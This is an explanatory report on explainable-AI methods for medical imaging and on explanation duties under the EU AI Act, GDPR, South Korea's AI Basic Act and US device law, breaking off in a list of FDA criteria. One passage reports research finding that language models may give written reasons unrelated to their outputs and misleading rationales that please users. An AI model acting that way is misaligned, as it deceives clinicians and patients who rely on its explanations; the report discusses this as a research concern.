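# Explainable AI and legal explanation requirements in medicine, transport and industrial control

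## What AI explanations are and how regulators might use them

Explainable AI (XAI) is a research field that develops methods for explaining, in a form people can read, why an AI model gave a certain output or how the model behaves in general. The field exists because most current models are neural networks, which acquire millions of numerical weights during training instead of following rules that a programmer wrote and others can read. Nobody can tell by reading those weights why a model made a diagnosis or braked a car. Doctors, drivers and factory operators still act on the outputs, and lawmakers, especially in the European Union, now require explanations of some of them.

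AI explanations take many forms, one of which is a heat map of the parts of an image that most influenced the result. In *CheXNet*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) trained a 121-layer network on most of a public collection of 112,120 frontal chest X-rays. For each image, the network returns a probability of pneumonia and a heat map. On 420 test images, its average agreement score with four radiologists was 0.435, compared with 0.387 for the radiologists with one another. Newer work still pairs a probability with a heat map. *Explainable Deep Learning for Pediatric Pneumonia Detection in Chest X-Ray Images* (2026), for example, adds two kinds of heat map to a detector for children.

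Suppose such a network returns a probability of 0.80 for one patient. Because people cannot read the model, a developer can use a separate method after training to compute a post-hoc explanation. Alternatively, the developer can build an interpretable model from the start, one simple enough for a person to follow its steps.

### How the main methods work

A saliency map gives each region of an image a number for its share in the output and shows the numbers as colours. It is the pictorial form of feature attribution, the general name for explanations that put a number on each input. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, compute theirs from the last image-processing layer of the network. That layer holds a stack of small grids, called feature maps, which respond to different visual patterns. Software works out how much the pneumonia score would rise if the cells of a given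 map rose slightly, and averages those figures into one weight per map. It then adds the maps together in proportion to their weights:

$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

Here $A^k$ is the $k$-th feature map and $\alpha_k$ is its weight. ReLU sets every negative value to zero, so the picture shows only evidence for pneumonia. For the patient above, the output might be a warm-colored patch over the lower left lung. The patch would be blurry because the maps in the team's networks measured 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels on an image 224 pixels wide.

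A saliency map shows which parts of an image influenced a network's output, but not how the network used them. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of a husky photograph whose saliency maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. Likewise, a radiologist who sees a highlighted patch over the left lung cannot tell from the map how the network used that patch.

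LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) needs no access to the inside of the network. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, cut the image into patches of similar pixels, grey out random selections of patches, and run the network on each altered image. They then fit a simple linear model, which has one weight per patch, to the recorded outputs. The fit minimises

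$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

where $f(z)$ is the network's output for an altered image, $g(z')$ is the simple model's prediction from the list of patches left visible, and $\pi_x(z)$ is a weight that grows as the altered image gets closer to the original. A cap on the number of patches keeps the result short. The X-ray might yield two patches over the lower left lung with large positive weights and one beside the heart with a small negative weight. LIME aims only at local fidelity, meaning agreement with the network in the neighbourhood of this one image. And since the altered images are a random sample, a second run can produce different weights, a source of uncertainty that *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines.

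SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) also gives each patch a number, but takes its rule from game theory, where Shapley values divide a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the patches as the players and the network's output as the payoff:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

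$F$ is the set of all patches, $i$ is the patch being examined, and $S$ is any group of the other patches. $f(S)$ is the network's output when only the patches in $S$ are known. The term in square brackets is the change in output when patch $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction is the share of all possible orders of adding patches in which exactly the patches in $S$ come before $i$. $\phi_i$ is therefore the average change in output from adding patch $i$, taken over all possible orders.

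The patch values add up to the difference between the model's output for the patient and a base value, which is the model's average output when it has no information about the image. If the base value is 0.10 and the output for the patient is 0.80, the patch values add up to 0.70. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They add two other properties. Missingness means that a missing input gets a value of zero, and consistency means that an input's value does not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more. Only one way of assigning the values has all three properties.

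That uniqueness depends on how one defines "known", because a network cannot process an image with missing patches. Lundberg and Lee define $f(S)$ as the expected output given the known patches, which requires knowledge of how patches occur together in real X-rays. A common shortcut fills the gaps as if the patches were independent of one another, so it can combine the top of one patient's lung with the base of another's. Exact computation is also impractical for images, because with 50 patches the sum for a single patch covers more than 500 trillion groups. Software therefore estimates the sum from a sample of groups.

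A counterfactual explanation drops the question of shares and states what change in the input would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the case of a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 who would have got the loan with £45,000. Their search looks for a new input $x'$ that solves

$$\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x')$$

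The first term pushes the output towards the desired result $y'$, and the second measures distance and keeps $x'$ close to the original $x$. Raising $\lambda$ step by step puts more weight on reaching $y'$. With a suitable distance measure, $x'$ differs from $x$ in only one or two values. For example, one explanation from a diabetes model was that the patient would have a risk score of 0.51 if their serum insulin level were 154.3.

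A counterfactual explanation for an X-ray is a second image of the same chest, altered until the network no longer detects pneumonia. Wachter and colleagues noted that searching for the smallest change to an image tends to find tiny alterations that flip the output but make the image unrealistic. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, train a separate image generator to show how the same patient would have looked under other circumstances. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) uses only the classifier and reports far smaller changes than generative models need. It isn't obvious which approach a clinician should prefer, because small changes stay close to the patient's own image, while a generator is more likely to produce anatomy that a radiologist would recognise.

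Surrogate rules explain a network by imitating it. An analyst can run the network on thousands of X-rays, record the outputs, and train a small decision tree to reproduce them. The method Anchors finds a rule for a single case, such as "if these two patches are visible, the output stays 'pneumonia' in 95% of altered images". But Rudin points out that a surrogate that agrees with the network in 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%. Even a surrogate that matches the network almost perfectly may use different inputs. Rudin's example is a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the American data, so a surrogate could reproduce the predictions with a rule about race that the model does not contain.

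Rudin recommends using interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, and finds that they lose little or no accuracy on records with meaningful columns, such as age or blood pressure. Images are harder because a single pixel has no meaning on its own. One solution is the concept bottleneck model, which first predicts named findings and then derives the diagnosis from them. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2026) uses 11 findings and a table in which a radiologist marked how strongly each finding is linked to each disease. Pneumonia has strong links to consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus), pneumonitis and infection, and weaker links to opacities, nodular disease and pleural disease. The model treats each disease as a possible cause of its linked findings and uses Bayes' rule to infer diseases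 from findings. Its output for a patient might be "pneumonia: consolidation, opacities".

This is closer to how a radiologist talks, but only the second stage of the model is readable. An ordinary neural network still turns the image into findings, and the second stage doesn't explain why that network reported consolidation. Some findings are also so close to the diagnosis that a doctor learns little from them, as in "pneumonia, because infection."

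The remaining kind of explanation is the written reasons that language models produce. Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis*, trained a model that writes out a step-by-step reading of the X-ray, including doubts and alternative diagnoses, before it gives its result. They first trained it on examples of such reasoning and then rewarded it for listing the abnormalities correctly. A model can still produce a correct list while giving reasons that played no part in producing it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) questions whether a model's account of itself reflects real introspection. It adds that asking for an explanation may change the decision, and that models may produce coherent but misleading rationales to please the user. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, dispute the common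 claim that a written explanation is unfaithful if it omits a hint that influenced the answer. They argue that any short text leaves things out and that an incomplete account can still be true.

### Faithfulness, stability, validation and causal evidence

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model actually computed, whereas plausibility is how well the explanation fits what a person expects. Most of the pneumonia images in the training data might come from one hospital, whose scanner prints a marker in the corner of the film. If the patient's heat map highlights that marker, either the network has learned to read the marker or the map is wrong about the network. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) stress in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of ways to evaluate explanations, that a viewer cannot tell which is true by looking. An unfaithful map that highlights the diseased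 lung would be worse, because it would reassure the radiologist about a network that in fact depends on the marker.

Nobody can observe a network's reasoning directly, so tests of faithfulness use proxies. For example, a tester may blank out the regions that a map marks as important and check whether the predicted probability falls. Proxies rest on different assumptions and can give different results, which is why *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

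An explanation method is stable if it gives similar explanations when run repeatedly on the same X-ray and when run on two nearly identical X-rays. Stability alone does not make a method useful. For example, a method that coloured the left lung on every X-ray would be perfectly stable, but its explanations would be the same whatever the AI had based its output on.

A validated explanation is one that someone has tested for faithfulness or for usefulness to its users, not just illustrated with a few good pictures. Technical measurements test faithfulness, and experiments with people test usefulness. One kind of test can't replace the other, since a faithful heat map may still fail to help a doctor. Safety engineers use "validation" differently, to mean checking whether a whole system is the right one for its purpose. A pneumonia detector can be validated in that sense even if nobody has tested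 its heat maps.

Causal evidence comes from changing something and observing the effect, not just noting that two things occur together. It can concern the model or the world, and the two are easy to confuse. Greying out a patch of an image and running the network again is a real experiment, but it tests only the network. Pneumonia causes the opacity on the film, so removing the opacity from the picture does not treat the disease. The insulin example has the same limit because it describes the score, and Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their method uses no causal model of the world. Rafferty and colleagues use "causal" to describe arrows from disease to finding that a radiologist drew and training then weighted. The arrows reflect sensible medical knowledge, but the study did not test them by intervention.

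### Who wants an explanation, and of what

*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft engineering standard based on the observation that no single explanation suits everyone. The draft sets separate transparency levels, from 0 to 5, for five groups: users, the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers with their expert witnesses. Four audiences matter most for comparing law and method, and the draft's list needs one adjustment because the person a decision affects is often not the user.

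The affected person, here the patient, wants to know why this happened to them and whether they can do anything about it. Wachter and colleagues separate three aims: understanding the decision, contesting it, and learning what would bring a better result next time. A loan applicant can pursue all three, but a patient can hardly change what a medical image shows. The patient mainly needs to know what part the software played in the diagnosis and whether a doctor checked it.

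The professional user, here the radiologist, has to decide whether to rely on the network's output for a particular patient. A useful explanation helps the radiologist tell whether the network is right, and is quick enough to use during a reading.

A certifying body assesses whether a product is safe and fit for its stated use in general, not for any one patient. European product law does this through conformity assessment, in which the maker or an outside body checks that a product meets its legal requirements before it is sold. At the lowest level of the P7001 draft, the certifier needs documents that show how the maker verified and validated the system. Higher levels can require source code, test materials and the origin of the training data.

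In many safety-critical industries the maker also writes a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the X-ray model, the main claim might be that it is acceptably safe as a second reader of adult chest films. This would rest on narrower claims, such as that the network misses few cases and that it does not depend on hospital markers, each of which needs its own evidence. The maker might offer heat maps as evidence for the claim about markers. That claim is then only as strong as the evidence that the maps are faithful, so relying on an unvalidated explanation weakens the safety case.

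Accident investigators need to establish what happened and what caused it. Winfield and colleagues say investigators want a record of events before and during the accident, like that from an aircraft's flight recorder, and ideally a record of the system's internal decision process. Sheh and Monteath (2018) argue in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* that forensic work requires an explanation drawn from the decision process itself. They think a plausible explanation that only fits the observed behaviour may be good enough for an owner puzzled by a service robot, but it may have little to do with the underlying fault.

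### Four kinds of mismatch

Law and method can miss each other in four ways, and each calls for a different repair.

A *missing method* is a case where the law requires something that no available method supplies. For example, an investigator may want to know why training left the network with a particular fault. Sheh and Monteath distinguish explanations of how a model used its inputs from explanations of how the training data produced the model, and found in 2018 that XAI research had largely neglected the second kind. Some techniques identify influential training examples, but this only partly answers the investigator's question. None of the methods described above can complete the answer, and only further research or a different choice of model could solve the problem.

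An *untested method* supplies the right kind of explanation, but nobody has validated it. The paediatric study mentioned earlier presents representative Grad-CAM and LIME pictures to illustrate how the two methods make its detector interpretable. These pictures may be faithful to how the detector works, but they are not evidence of that on their own, so a regulator who accepted them would be taking the developer's word. The remedy is to test the method, which takes less work than inventing a new one.

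An *unrequested explanation* is one that the law does not require. For example, a manufacturer may attach a heat map to every X-ray while the certifier is waiting for test reports and a description of the training data. The map may still help the radiologist, but buyers and inspectors may mistake the feature for compliance with a legal duty that it does not satisfy.

A law can require an explanation without giving a test of whether it is adequate. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) quotes the Act's duty to give people affected by certain decisions "clear and meaningful explanations". That phrase does not settle whether a bank could meet the duty by giving a rejected applicant a list of SHAP values or a single counterfactual. The bank cannot take a threshold from the research either. Dembinsky and colleagues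 sorted the metrics in 362 publications into 41 groups and found that few have a clear threshold for a good score. To rank methods against the Act, Sovrano and colleagues had to score them on a five-point scale based on their own reading of the literature.

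## What general AI and data laws say about explanation, and which sectors they reach

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the broadest law that requires explanations of AI systems. It sorts systems by risk and applies nearly all of its explanation duties to high-risk systems, the class with the strictest product requirements. These duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name, while a deployer uses a system professionally (definitions reproduced in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke). For the X-ray model, the software company is the provider, the hospital is the deployer, and the patient is an "affected person".

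The EU AI Act provisions that matter most for explanation are Article 11 with Annex IV, Article 13, Article 14 and Article 86. None of them mentions SHAP, heat maps, counterfactuals or any other XAI method, or requires providers to choose an interpretable model.

### What providers and deployers owe under the AI Act

Article 11, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the provider to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. The documentation is for national authorities and notified bodies, the outside organisations that assess products before sale. Article 11 does not give the hospital or the patient a right to read it.

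Annex IV of the EU AI Act lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation. The provider must describe the system's general logic, the main design choices, what the system optimises for and "the relevance of the different parameters". The last phrase is hard to apply to a neural network. If "parameters" means the learned weights, nobody can state the relevance of each of several million. If it means the inputs, a provider could report SHAP values averaged over many patients, but a plain-language list of the inputs might also be enough.

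Two other points in Annex IV come close to a duty to validate explanations. The provider must assess which technical measures deployers need to interpret outputs. It must also report the metrics it used to measure accuracy, robustness and compliance with the other requirements for high-risk systems, and include signed and dated test reports. Since those requirements include Article 13, an assessor could reasonably ask a provider that relies on heat maps for evidence that the maps are faithful. But Annex IV requires this information only "as applicable" and sets no metric for an explanation. A provider could report the accuracy of its X-ray model in detail, add a few sample heat maps, and argue that the file is complete.

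Article 13 in the European Commission's text requires the provider to design the system so that its operation is "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". The provider must also give deployers instructions for use, which cover the intended purpose, the tested level of accuracy and the known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. "Where applicable", the instructions must also describe the system's technical ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output.

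How much explanation the law requires depends on what it means to interpret an output. On a narrow reading, a radiologist can interpret a probability of 0.80 without any account of the network's reasoning, if the instructions state how often patients with that score turn out to have pneumonia and on which kinds of film the figure is unreliable. On a wider reading, the radiologist also needs some idea of why this patient scored 0.80. The words "where applicable" favour the narrow reading, because they imply that some lawful high-risk systems have no explanation function to describe. The separate mention of explaining an output favours the wider one, because lawmakers would probably not have listed the function if accuracy figures were always enough. Providers seem more likely to follow the narrow reading, because error rates are easier to document than reasons.

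Article 14 in the European Commission's text requires the provider to build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people the deployer assigns to oversee it must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice anomalies, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. They must also be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account, "for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". XAI methods fit that description, but the text includes such tools only as an example and only if they are available, so a provider could offer training or a confidence score instead.

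Article 14 also requires that overseers can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) questions whether awareness is the right target. It argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects the tool's design and the setting in which people use it, both of which can cause the bias, and proposes that technical standards draw on behavioural research. The duty to help overseers interpret outputs can also conflict with the duty to keep them aware of automation bias. A heat map may help a radiologist interpret an output but also make a wrong output more convincing. Article 14 contains no rule for that case, and a provider can resolve it only by testing the tool with users.

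Article 86 in the European Commission's text is the only one of the four that gives a right to the affected person. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The person must also believe that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then require the deployer to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The article sets no deadline or format for the explanation.

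The deployer must explain the decision rather than the model. An emergency department might tell a patient that its software rated the case as less urgent, that pulse, temperature and reported symptoms were the main factors, and that a nurse agreed. This sounds clear and meaningful, but it is true only if those factors drove the software's rating, which the hospital can't find out by itself. It needs the information from the provider, whose duty to supply it under Article 13 holds only "where applicable". The hospital's duty has no such qualification, so a hospital that buys a tool without an explanation function may owe the patient an explanation it can't check.

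### Which systems the duties cover

A system becomes high-risk through either Annex I, which lists existing product-safety laws, or Annex III, which lists sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published for consultation in May 2026, set out two conditions for an AI system to be high-risk under Annex I. The system must be a product covered by one of the laws listed there, or a safety component of such a product, and that law must require an outside body to carry out a conformity assessment of the product. The guidelines leave the sorting of products by risk to the product laws.

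A component counts as a safety component if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, as with software that triggers a safe stop. It also counts if its failure would endanger people or property, whatever its purpose. The European Commission gives the example of an AI system that tunes combustion in a household gas boiler. The system is meant to save energy, but it is a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide. Software that only schedules the heating around a family's habits is not a safety component, because its failure would cause no more than discomfort and extra expense.

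Annex I has two parts with different legal effects. Section A lists laws on medical devices, toys, lifts and several other products. For high-risk systems in these products, Articles 11, 13 and 14 apply directly, and the provider can combine the AI and product documentation in a single file. In medicine, these duties add to the existing device rules (Eglovitch, 2026, *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*).

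Section B lists the laws on cars, aircraft, trains and ships and, since July 2026, machinery. Under Article 2(2) of the AI Act, as reworded by the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), only the classification rule, a provision on real-world testing and a group of final provisions apply to AI systems in these products. The final provisions require the Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes rules under the sector laws. Those requirements include Articles 11, 13 and 14, which can therefore apply to a car or an aircraft indirectly, through vehicle or aviation rules. Article 86 can't apply this way because it is in a different chapter of the Act. The machinery provisions list further articles that the Commission must carry over, but Article 86 is not among them.

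Annex III lists uses rather than products. A listed system can still be exempt from high-risk classification if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. In *Essential Services*, a page of examples, the European Commission applies this exemption to software that summarises medical reports for an official who then reads the relevant material before deciding on benefits.

Article 86 covers only the systems listed in Annex III, except those in point 2, critical infrastructure. The table applies the four provisions to six systems, on the assumption that the X-ray reader, like most diagnostic software, needs an outside assessment and that the grid controller is a safety component.

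| System | Route into the Act | Article 11 | Article 13 | Article 14 | Article 86 | Duties start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray reader | Annex I, Section A | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 2 August 2028 |
| Emergency triage tool without diagnostic functions | Annex III, point 5(d) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Automated car | Annex I, Section B | Only through vehicle rules | Only through vehicle rules | Only through vehicle rules | No | Depends on vehicle rules |
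| Aircraft landing aid | Annex I, Section B | Only through aviation rules | Only through aviation rules | Only through aviation rules | No | Depends on aviation rules |
| Robot safety function | Annex I, Section B | Only through machinery rules | Only through machinery rules | Only through machinery rules | No | By 2 August 2028 |
| Power-grid controller | Annex III, point 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, expressly excluded | 2 December 2027 |

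Only one of the six gives an affected person a right to an explanation under Article 86. Neither a patient whose X-ray the software misread nor a pedestrian whom an automated car failed to detect has that right. The exclusion of critical infrastructure is less convincing when a grid controller cuts power to a district where a resident depends on home dialysis, though it is understandable if the controller is seen as managing electricity and not people.

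The triage tool is in the table because Annex III, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". The European Commission's example is software that ranks patients in an emergency department "without performing clinical assessment" or diagnosis. It is unclear how a tool that both ranks and assesses patients would be classified. The example suggests that software with a diagnostic function belongs under the medical device route, and the patient would then lose the right under Article 86. That would be odd, since the patient would have a stronger claim against software that sorts by simple criteria than against software that makes a medical judgement.

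The wording of the Act better supports a wider reading. Annex III contains no exception for diagnostic tools, and in 2026 the European Parliament and Council added a rule for systems that fall under both Section A and Annex III, which presupposes that such systems exist. The draft guidelines also support this reading because, as Osborne Clarke reports, they treat a whole complex system as high-risk if one of its modules serves an Annex III use. If an X-ray reader is sold with a module that ranks emergency patients by urgency, the whole product might then fall under Annex III. No court has yet settled which reading is correct.

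Annex III also covers access to care. An AI system that public authorities use to assess who is eligible for a mammogram invitation is high-risk under another part of point 5, according to the same European Commission page. A woman whom the system wrongly leaves out could therefore ask for an explanation under Article 86, but she could not ask for one if she were invited and different software then missed her tumour.

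For the power grid, it is hard to decide what counts as a safety component. *Critical Infrastructure*, the European Commission's page of examples for that point, includes a system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdown. It excludes one that detects anomalies so that a human operator can check them. Both systems use the same data and inform the same person. The Commission seems to distinguish them because other safeguards continue to work if the excluded system fails, but an engineer would need to know the layout of the whole control room to apply that test. The page also excludes demand forecasting and a forecast of grid imbalances, although the Commission accepts that a failure of the imbalance forecast "can affect grid stability". A company that wrongly classifies its product as out of scope will prepare none of the documentation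 described above.

### The 2026 amendments and the missing standards

Almost none of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council signed Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 8 July 2026. It took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the duties for Annex III systems would have started. It postponed those duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the duties for Annex I systems by one year, to 2 August 2028.

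The lawmakers gave late standards as a main reason, along with the slow appointment of national authorities. Those who follow a harmonised technical standard are presumed to comply with the law once the EU has published a reference to it in the Official Journal. Such a standard could supply the test of adequacy that the Act lacks by specifying, for instance, how a provider must check that a heat map is faithful, or how many radiologists must try it before sale. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their April 2025 deadline for the first set. Their drafting programme includes a standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, which would bear directly on Articles 13 and 14.

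Providers can comply without a standard, but Annex IV then requires them to describe in detail the solutions they adopted instead. Certain product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has followed harmonised standards. For a product with high-risk AI, the amended Article 43 allows this only if the manufacturer has also followed harmonised standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, for all of the AI requirements. Until such standards or specifications exist, the manufacturer has to pay for an outside assessment.

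The European Parliament and Council also amended the definition of a safety component, so that a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risk. A new paragraph in Article 6 excludes systems used solely for convenience, efficiency, automation, user assistance or quality control where these do not concern safety. The next paragraph restores any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. This limits the effect of the exclusion, and the combustion software in the gas boiler would still qualify. The definition covers danger to property as well as to people, but the restoring paragraph mentions only health and safety, so a convenience feature whose failure could ruin a machine without hurting anyone now seems to fall outside the definition.

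The Act's requirements may be reduced further for medical devices and other Section A products. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where these requirements, including Articles 11, 13 and 14, can be limited because the product law already gives equivalent protection. How much of Article 13 still applies to an AI system that reads X-rays will depend on whether the Commission treats the information duties in device law as equivalent.

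The rules are most lenient for existing products. Under the amended Article 111, the duties apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The European Parliament and Council explain in a recital that selling one unit before that date also exempts later units of the same type and model. A company that sells its first X-ray reader in July 2028 could keep selling that model for years without meeting Article 13. The recital does not mention retraining on new data, which changes a network's behaviour but not its architecture. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, a deadline that may apply to many tools used in public hospitals.

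Article 86 originally had the general start date of 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of *Article 86*. The amendments postpone only three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the right to an explanation has formally applied since August 2026. But the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules that make a system high-risk start in December 2027. The most natural conclusion is that nobody can use the right before then. The exemption for existing products probably restricts it afterwards too, because Article 111 suspends the whole regulation for operators of such systems, not only Chapter III.

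In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, signed an open letter asking for a two-year pause and complaining that the rules were unclear and overlapping. Their strongest argument is about overlap. A machine builder could have faced two sets of documentation for one robot and two sets of standards, one of which did not yet exist. Companies that designed an explanation function in 2026 also risked having to redo it when a standard was published.

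Opponents thought postponing the core high-risk rules would remove protection and offer nothing in return. In November 2025, more than 120 civil society organisations and trade unions, including the network European Digital Rights, attacked the wider package of digital reforms as a historic rollback of fundamental rights. In a milder joint opinion of January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities expressed concern about the postponement and suggested keeping the original dates for some duties, such as transparency.

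The critics are right that postponement alone does not improve any explanation. A provider could have documented its model and tested its heat maps by August 2026 without a standard to follow. The industry argument holds only if standards with usable criteria arrive in the extra time, and the final law does little to guarantee that. The Commission had proposed linking the start of the duties to when standards became available, with the present dates as the latest possible ones. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates, so companies know when the duties begin, but if the standards are late again, providers will be in the same position as before the delay. The exemption for existing products is a more lasting loss than the delay because it has no end date for private users.

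### The GDPR right and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has imposed a duty to explain since May 2018, and the postponement does not affect it. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as decisions necessary for a contract, but even then the person can demand human intervention and contest the outcome. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right of access to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The controller, meaning whoever decides why and how the personal data are processed, must provide this information, and the person can ask for it at any time.

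Lawyers argued for years over whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered the question on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk in an automated assessment. She wanted to know how the agency had reached that rating.

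The Court held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to arrive at the credit profile. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every computational step is sufficient. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If the controller claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

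The suggestion about different data describes a counterfactual explanation of the kind Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. No other ruling or statute discussed here comes as close to endorsing a particular type of XAI. The words "actually applied" may be just as important, because they imply that an explanation must be faithful to the model, and a surrogate with rules of its own would not be. A counterfactual taken from the model itself is true of the model by construction, since anyone can run the changed data and see the new output. But it shows only one way to a different result and leaves out the rest of the procedure, so it isn't certain to satisfy a court in every case.

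The GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply only partly to medicine and hardly at all to the other sectors. Most AI in hospitals advises a doctor, and a decision that the doctor really makes falls outside Article 22 because it is not based solely on automated processing. The Court's earlier *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023 (C-634/21) narrows this exception. It treated a credit score as itself an automated decision because a bank drew strongly on it. By analogy, a triage score that nurses almost always follow might count as the decision, although the Court has not applied this reasoning to a hospital. Article 22 is harder to apply when a car brakes or a robot stops, because the software responds to an obstacle and does not evaluate a person from their data.

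Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions about them only where other EU law does not already provide one. According to an opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, this means Article 86 matters only when Articles 15 and 22 of the GDPR give the person no explanation. If triage software assigns places in the queue by itself, the patient should therefore rely on the GDPR. If a nurse reviews each ranking and sometimes changes it, the GDPR right probably does not apply, and the patient would rely on Article 86 from December 2027. A GDPR explanation concerns the logic of the processing, while under Article 86 the hospital could describe the software's role and the main reasons for the decision.

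The GDPR provisions may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which fully automated decisions are allowed. A company could then rely on contractual necessity even if a human could have made the same decision. The proposal would also make it easier for a company to refuse access requests it considers abusive, including those made under Article 15(1)(h). These changes are in a separate bill, and the regulation of July 2026 amends neither Article 15 nor Article 22.

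### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, applies its strictest duties to "high-impact AI", meaning systems that can seriously affect life, physical safety or fundamental rights in listed fields. These fields include energy supply, drinking water, healthcare, medical devices, nuclear facilities, the operation of vehicles and transport systems, hiring and lending. Of the six systems in the table, only the factory robot falls outside the listed fields, because they do not include general manufacturing.

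Article 34 requires companies that offer high-impact AI to draw up and carry out a plan for explaining the result, the main criteria behind it, and an overview of the data used to develop the system. Article 86 of the EU Act does not require an explanation of training data. Article 3, which sets out general principles, adds that affected persons should be able to receive a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria and principles behind a result. This wording resembles Article 86 but does not exclude infrastructure or regulated products.

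The Korean duty is broad in scope but weaker in force. The explanation plan applies only as far as is technically feasible, and the Article 3 principle only as far as is technically and reasonably possible. A company with an opaque neural network could argue that no faithful explanation is feasible, which would excuse the systems that people find hardest to understand. The EU text contains no such excuse for the deployer. Enforcement is also light. A company that ignores an order to correct a violation faces a fine of at most 30 million won (roughly €18,000), and the government announced a grace period of at least a year on fines.

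## Explanation requirements for medical AI

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU AI Act, but its medical device law gives developers an unusual incentive to explain their software's advice. Some software that advises clinicians is exempt from regulation as a device if clinicians can check the basis for its advice. Developers of software that doesn't qualify have to show that it works, and explaining the model's reasoning is only a small part of that. EU device law has no such exemption, and the AI Act's duties apply in addition to it.

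### The US exemption for decision-support software

Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Exempt software is legally not a medical device, so the developer can sell it without clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that regulates devices. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a final but non-binding guidance document, gives the agency's reading of the law. To qualify, software must meet all four of these criteria:

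1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as an ECG.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Its purpose includes letting that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

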